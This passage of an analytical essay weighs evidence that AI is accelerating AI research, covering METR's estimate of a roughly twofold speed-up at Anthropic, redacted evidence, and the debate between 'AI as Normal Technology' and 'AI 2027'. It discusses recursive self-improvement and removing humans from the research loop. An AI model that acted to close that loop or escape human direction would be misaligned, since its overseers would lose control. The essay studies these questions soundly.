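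The poll avoided this problem by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. Anthropic still expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, because people can overestimate how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge the size of the effect. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, which it thought provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

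### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic also tests Claude directly on research tasks. In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

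A longer project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

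Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestions of November 2025's best model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

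The researcher had gone wrong in every case behind these percentages, so the percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong in one decision in five, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions about 29% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still evidence of improvement, because the test stayed the same.

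### The ceiling on the conservative reading

Anthropic's "conservative reading" is that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired research taste. This assumes that setting directions takes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people must always do 5% of the work, research can never go more than 20 times as fast. The human share would have to keep shrinking for the acceleration to compound, which seems impossible if Claude never acquires taste.

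One possible reply is Anthropic's argument that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that flashes of insight are rare. A team that can easily test a hundred ideas needs less judgement about which one to test, so people's share of the work could shrink even if Claude's judgement never improved. But the extra tests would need compute, so chips would limit progress instead of people.

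The essay describes three futures. Progress may stall, either because more data and compute can't produce good judgement or because chips and electricity run short. AI may do most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. Or AI may build its own successors, at a pace set by the available compute. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has yet begun to level off, and thinks the evidence points towards AI doing most of the work under human direction.

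Anthropic suggests that in that future, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For a hundredfold gain, people can do at most 1% of the original work, and for a thousandfold gain, at most 0.1%. Anthropic has already run into this limit on a smaller scale, because human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

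### From under 1% to 26% in six months

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how the models rate it could affect the result.

Two points are too few to extrapolate confidently. A straight line from 1% to 26% gains about four percentage points a month and reaches 100% in early 2028. But adoption of a new method often follows an S-curve. On that curve, if the ratio of AI-led work to other work kept multiplying at the same rate, Claude would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which falls between the two, with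 research close to full automation by the end of 2027.

A rising share doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 35% faster. AI also speeds up the other 74%, but the index doesn't measure by how much. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of research. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report Anthropic published with the model that same month, found no sustained doubling due to AI. It put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, according to Mowshowitz.

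Anthropic watches for a doubling because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic crosses it if progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

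Anthropic had been closer to doubling the speed of its research with AI than it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

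A reader of the public version would probably have imagined something well short of double, though the two versions don't flatly contradict each other. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

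### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 staff and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how much algorithms had improved. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

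Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, this surprised them because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

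The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, and it guesses AI's share is about 80%.

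Staff reports are consistent with this but add little support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered without much thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

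People were still directing the work, and staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, with only a little from research that AI did alone. METR saw signs, however, that AI working alone would soon matter more. This fits the earlier argument that acceleration can begin well before full automation. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking that possibility.

### A steeper line or a single step

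The 1.9 figure depends a good deal on how METR analyses the index. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's early models may have scored below their true ability, making later growth look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make them a poor comparison.

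One large step can also raise the average pace. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equal to five months of normal progress. Opus 4.7, a smaller advance released slightly later, was within the margin of error of the line. Even if the underlying trend had stayed at 13.6 points a year, this single jump would have raised the year's progress by about 43%.

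The choice of start date for the new trend strongly affects the estimated growth rate when only a few models follow it. When Anthropic started the new trend at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the growth rate appeared to have risen 4.3-fold. That figure was not a sound basis for extrapolation, and METR's lower estimate benefits from several more months of data.

The later models are the best evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that, with only the public models, one could describe the record as one step at Mythos with the old trend continuing on either side. But Anthropic has since trained at least three more models that it hasn't released, which it finished between July and October and which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Adding new unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9. By the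 figures above, doubling the pace adds 13.6 points in a year, and the Mythos jump accounts for less than half of them.

A trend can also steepen for reasons other than AI labour. Epoch AI compared several curves with the data since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. People invented the reasoning method, so AI labour does not explain all of the acceleration since 2023.

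METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the early reasoning models, so they are less likely to explain what followed. But companies could have kept finding better ways to train such models, and METR allows that causes of this kind may have contributed in late 2025. It also lists other reasons its estimate could be too high. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

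### Evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Cotra points out that the removed parts include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can therefore partly examine how METR got the 1.9, but they have to take the 80% on trust.

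Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much.

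His argument for secrecy is reasonable if the evidence contains research methods. It is less convincing for figures such as staff numbers or the broad split of compute, which might help outsiders judge the claim without revealing how to train a model. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and of its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

METR thought the August risk report understated the acceleration. This is evidence against the suspicion that a company about to sell shares to the public would exaggerate how fast its technology was improving. Anthropic also has reason to prefer a low figure, because a higher one could cross a threshold in its own policy. METR's independence matters most here, but it doesn't resolve ambiguous data. METR says that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that its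 own staff disagreed about it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet repeat the measurement. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models for METR's November update, but the 1.9 estimate relies partly on models that only Anthropic can run. If those models are released, outsiders will be able to check part of the estimate by testing whether they score as expected. The cause of the improvement will be harder to verify, because a finished model's scores don't show how much AI helped to build it.

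### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She starts with the doubling and works backwards through each input.

AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. AI has not made compute grow faster, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If each had contributed half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the doubling and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

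Improving algorithms takes both human labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute has not sped up, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms. A twofold to threefold gain then requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 times as fast because new ideas become harder to find, though she stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower.

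She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain reported by staff. The match is weak support, because modest changes to the assumptions can change the answer enough to fit almost any survey result. For a 2.5-fold gain in algorithms, researchers would need to be 4 times as fast if labour counted for two thirds of research and compute for one third, but 16 times as fast if labour counted for only one third.

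Cotra's calculation bears on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop an acceleration. Under the more pessimistic assumption described earlier, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited extra labour on the same chips would only double research effort, which could not make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, either labour can replace experiments more easily than this assumption allows, or Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments than the old trend implied. The second explanation remains possible because METR's confident statement about compute concerns training, not experiments.

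### How a steady pace can hide a growing contribution

Even if Anthropic's pace had not changed at all, AI could still have become much more important, because ideas get harder to find. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort has to triple every year to keep the pace steady.

Now suppose that growth in people and compute slows, so that they only double each year, and AI makes up the difference exactly:

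| Year | Research effort needed | People and compute | AI's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 |

By the end of the three years, AI would have more than tripled the research effort, and without it progress would have slowed. Algorithmic efficiency would still follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale throughout, so someone looking only at the plot might conclude that AI had made no difference. The steady rise of Epoch's public index since 2024 is therefore equally compatible with a large or a small contribution from AI, since the index can't separate AI's help from the growth of people and compute.

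The same reasoning makes a higher pace hard to sustain. At twice the old rate, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, so effort has to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If people and compute still triple, AI's multiplier has to triple every year too. Another year at this pace would be strong evidence that AI's help was still growing fast, even though the graph would show no further acceleration.

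If AI's help stopped growing, the speed-up would fade. Suppose new tools double research effort overnight and then never improve. In the simple equation from the earlier analysis, with *r* at 1, algorithms at first improve at twice the old rate, then at 1.4 times after six months and 1.2 times after a year. Their growth rate returns to normal, but they end up permanently about twice as good as they would have been, which is a lead of seven or eight months. A company can therefore have far more productive researchers than two years ago without a permanently faster rate of progress.

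Averaged over the year, that example looks like a 1.5-fold speed-up, although most of the effect has gone by the end. METR's 1.9 is also an average since October 2025, so it isn't enough to show that the current pace will last. The higher estimate from newer models and the recent increases in some growth rates are signs that the speed-up had not begun to fade by October. They don't establish that each gain in capability adds enough to research for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires about 15% per index point.

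OpenAI's published figures leave a similar gap. In October 2026, its agents completed far more of the research tasks that take people several hours than they had in March, but measurements from two dates can't show whether the rate of improvement rose as well. Reliable work improved far less, as Naam points out, so researchers who have to check every result will save less time than the higher success rates suggest, unless failures are easy to spot.

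METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and no comparable estimate for OpenAI separates the contributions of AI, people and compute. OpenAI reports that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Indian Express. To test whether OpenAI's research is already accelerating, an outside team would need scores for its unreleased models over several years and a record of how quickly its staff and compute grew over the same period, as METR had at Anthropic.

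## AI as Normal Technology and the slow spread of inventions

The trends in the earlier sections describe AI models or the companies that build them. To predict how soon AI will transform the economy, a forecaster could instead start from how long past inventions took to do so. That record covers a much longer period than any AI trend, and it suggests a much slower change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for starting there in *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's importance to that of electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" because they think it will probably spread as those technologies did, over decades, and that people and institutions will have time to shape its effects.

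### Four stages between a model and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and society reorganises around them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use programming as an example. A large language model is the method, and a code editor built on it is the product. People who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters, and the last stage would be software tailored to each person.

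AI methods can improve very quickly when a computer can generate the practice. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect more data. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took over two decades, because safety limited how much each version could practise on real roads.

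Much of the workplace knowledge needed to build a product is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry and sometimes in every firm. Until they do, test results can be misleading. Epic, a health software company, made a sepsis detection tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that information comes too late for a tool meant to warn doctors.

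With electricity, the last stage took longest. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

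Slow absorption spreads a technology's gains over more years. A technology that eventually doubles output adds about 1.4% a year to growth if the economy takes 50 years to absorb it, and about 15% a year if it takes five. An invention can therefore be as important as electricity without causing unusual growth in any single year.

### Whether automated research would remove the limits

Automating AI research would speed up the first of the four stages. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument that AI's effects will be slow would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Most of the limits lie outside the AI system, in regulation, habits, and knowledge that comes only from trying things on people.

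Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that automation would improve AI methods as much as its supporters expect. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they sidelined neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas break through less often in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, yet the transformer has been the dominant design for most of the past decade.

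This is a reason, though not a strong one, to expect less from a larger workforce. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and the transformer has been in use for almost all of that time, so rapid progress has not so far depended on replacing it.

In more recent statements, they take recursive self-improvement more seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He doesn't expect one, and he thinks nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

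When Anthropic published its September index of how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan replied that people were inferring too much from the chart. He argued that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating many tasks is different from automating the whole process. Even a more automated process may not bring faster progress, let alone an explosion. He expects that AI will eventually do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would then do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks, and would still limit the pace.

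He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe such work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI shortens the executing, but deciding and delivering resist automation for reasons that more capable models alone would not remove.

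METR's estimate, published several weeks after Narayanan's reply, suggests that automation has sped up progress at Anthropic. The company apparently expected something like this. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November blog post by an OpenAI employee, quotes a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. But a doubling with people still directing the work is compatible with Narayanan's account, since some acceleration is possible before a human bottleneck limits progress. A tenfold speed-up would be much harder to reconcile with his account.

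Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and he suggests that regulators focus on preventing a fully closed loop. His forecast is therefore partly a recommendation. If companies decide that the people in the loop are slowing them down, they have a commercial reason to remove them, and the experience of software engineers would then be a poor guide. The original essay's answer is that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That may restrain a bank or a hospital more than an AI company experimenting on its own models.

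### Two per cent a year

The economic version of the argument uses the trend in output per person. In the leading economies, output per person grew by about 2% a year while electricity spread, and at about the same rate while computers did. At that rate, it doubles in 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century.

Extending this trend of 2% growth looks more conservative, by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, than extending any trend in AI, because the growth trend has lasted far longer and already includes the effects of several technologies that seemed revolutionary when they were new. If the gains from earlier inventions are running out, AI could be as important as its supporters say and still only keep growth at 2%.

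Two considerations count against it. Before the Industrial Revolution output per person hardly grew, so the 2% rate is the result of an acceleration, which Roodman tried to model. The rate also comes from economies in which people did most of the work, and investment can't produce more people. If AI and robots could do that work, investment could produce more workers. Suppose $100,000 of chips and robots did work worth $100,000 a year, and the economy reinvested a quarter of its output in more of them. Output would grow by about 25% a year, before allowing for wear and tear.

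In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who later debated Kokotajlo, assess a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times as fast as in today's leading economies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that estimate, partly because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which the models have been tested.

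Their main complaint about the sceptics is that many of their arguments against explosive growth aren't quantified. Sceptics often say that physical limits or fixed inputs would soon stop the acceleration, but they don't show how much growth would be possible first.

As a rough calculation, suppose a tenth of the economy's spending goes on inputs that can't grow, such as land or services that customers insist on getting from people, and all other inputs grow a thousandfold. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, output rises about 500-fold. If it is 0.5, output can never rise more than tenfold, however much the other inputs grow. A nearly tenfold rise would still be explosive if it happened in ten years, since that means growth of about 26% a year. Over a century it would mean about 2.3% a year, which people could easily mistake for the old trend.

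So to justify the 2% forecast, the sceptic needs to name a bottleneck and also show that the economy would approach that limit slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages are the best argument for a slow approach. I'd use 2% as the starting point for the next few years, but it is a much weaker default for the rest of the century, because it assumes that AI never takes over most of the work.

### What adoption figures show

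Headline figures can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% three years after the first mass-market models. But most people used AI infrequently. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

Those figures imply that people were about 25% more productive during the hours when they used AI. If AI use spread to half of all working hours over a decade and the gain stayed at 25%, productivity would rise by 12.5% in total, or 1.2% a year. That would be large by ordinary standards but far short of an explosion. Someone who expects fast AI progress would reject the assumption that the gain stays at 25%.

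The difference between access and use appears in other data too. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These numbers predate the models that now write most of the code at AI companies, so they are better evidence about people's habits than about how useful AI is today.

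In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that reported using AI recently rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. The question's wording stayed the same, which matters because a broader question would raise the share by itself. If adoption followed an S-curve from this point, it would take about nine more years to reach 90% of firms. Even then, the survey would count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that had rebuilt itself around AI.

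Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. We would expect this gap from the sandwich if deciding and delivering still take as long as before. Still, a 30% increase is substantial for a technology this new. McKinsey's 2026 survey is less encouraging, because the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed flat. But a yes-or-no question can't show whether the effect grew at companies that already had one.

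The wider economy also looked normal in the spring of 2026. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published that May, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is but accepts their view of the labour market so far. He does so because GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

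By July, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue. That is only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, but AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year.

Forecasters who call themselves cautious could extend any of these trends:

| Quantity | Recent trend | After three more years |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person in leading economies | 2% a year | 6% higher |
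| Share of US firms using AI | 4 percentage points in eight months | 40% of firms |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3-fold a year | 27 times as high |
| Time horizon at 50% success | doubles every four months | 512 times as long |

All four rows could come true together. In 2029, models could have time horizons of several years while most firms don't use AI and the economy has grown by 6%. People who cite the first two rows to rebut someone who cites the last often don't disagree with that person about any of the numbers.

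The trends can't all last much longer than that. If revenue tripled every year for seven years, it would exceed everything the world now produces in a year. Before then, either revenue will grow far more slowly or the economy will grow far faster. Revenue growth is more likely to slow, but that could happen either when AI companies are as large as today's biggest technology firms or when they are doing a large part of the world's work.

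### Research does not wait for customers

An intelligence explosion would not require most firms to adopt AI. The companies that invent new AI methods are also their first users. They understand the work, need few outside approvals and can run many of their tests on a computer. When Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, only about a fifth of American firms used AI. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore very weak evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, although customers' spending does pay for the chips.

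Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, because they never based their forecast on capabilities stalling. They were puzzled when their essay gained readers after the disappointing release of GPT-5, and they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them either. Their position is consistent, but it means the time-horizon graph can neither support nor refute their thesis. They do say that achieving recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong.

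Some people expect fast progress in AI without an explosion. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* predicts "incredibly rapid AI progress" but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply a much smaller shortfall, since a loop at 0.6 of the required strength would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong.

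*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. It objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is a normal technology. An accelerating process can also begin gradually, as total research effort did in the calculation based on MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates. Ordinary economic statistics in 2026 can't be used to tell which view is right, because they fit both.

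### Common ground, and what remains

In July 2025, people from both sides met at a two-day workshop to look for firm disagreements about the near future, but found none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, to set out what they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

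Their agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work by itself and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. Automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so research would speed up, but not dramatically. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

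They expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. But none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029 as in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own.

Part of this agreement has not lasted. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* accepted the forecast for 2029 "only barely"; their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. A year later, their project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody slowed development. The prediction about science also looks less secure since OpenAI's announcements in mathematics, although people may reasonably disagree about whether a model that solves a problem chosen by humans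 has made a discovery independently.

Even if both sides are forecasting the arrival of strong AGI, they disagree about whether a company could build it in a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of a system and its environment together. On their view, AI would have to learn each kind of work through contact with real workplaces, and could learn only as fast as that contact allowed. *AI 2027* predicts that automated researchers will first find methods that produce the general ability, after which AI could learn a new job much as a capable new employee does. The electric motor is a poor precedent for such a system, because a motor could not help the factory owner redesign the factory.

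*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* also disagree about how far benchmark scores overstate useful ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, whatever the benchmarks show. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests of AI research as important evidence of how close automation is.

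A reader who commented on the exchange asked whether it was really so unlikely that AI would learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. That question bears more directly on the dispute than another survey of firms would. Evaluators could put successive models into unfamiliar jobs and record how much experience each needs before it works reliably. If the amount fell steeply with each generation, the need for real-world feedback would be slowing AI less and less, and forecasts based on how electricity spread would probably be too slow. If it hardly fell while benchmark scores kept rising, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence that real-world feedback is the limit they say it is.
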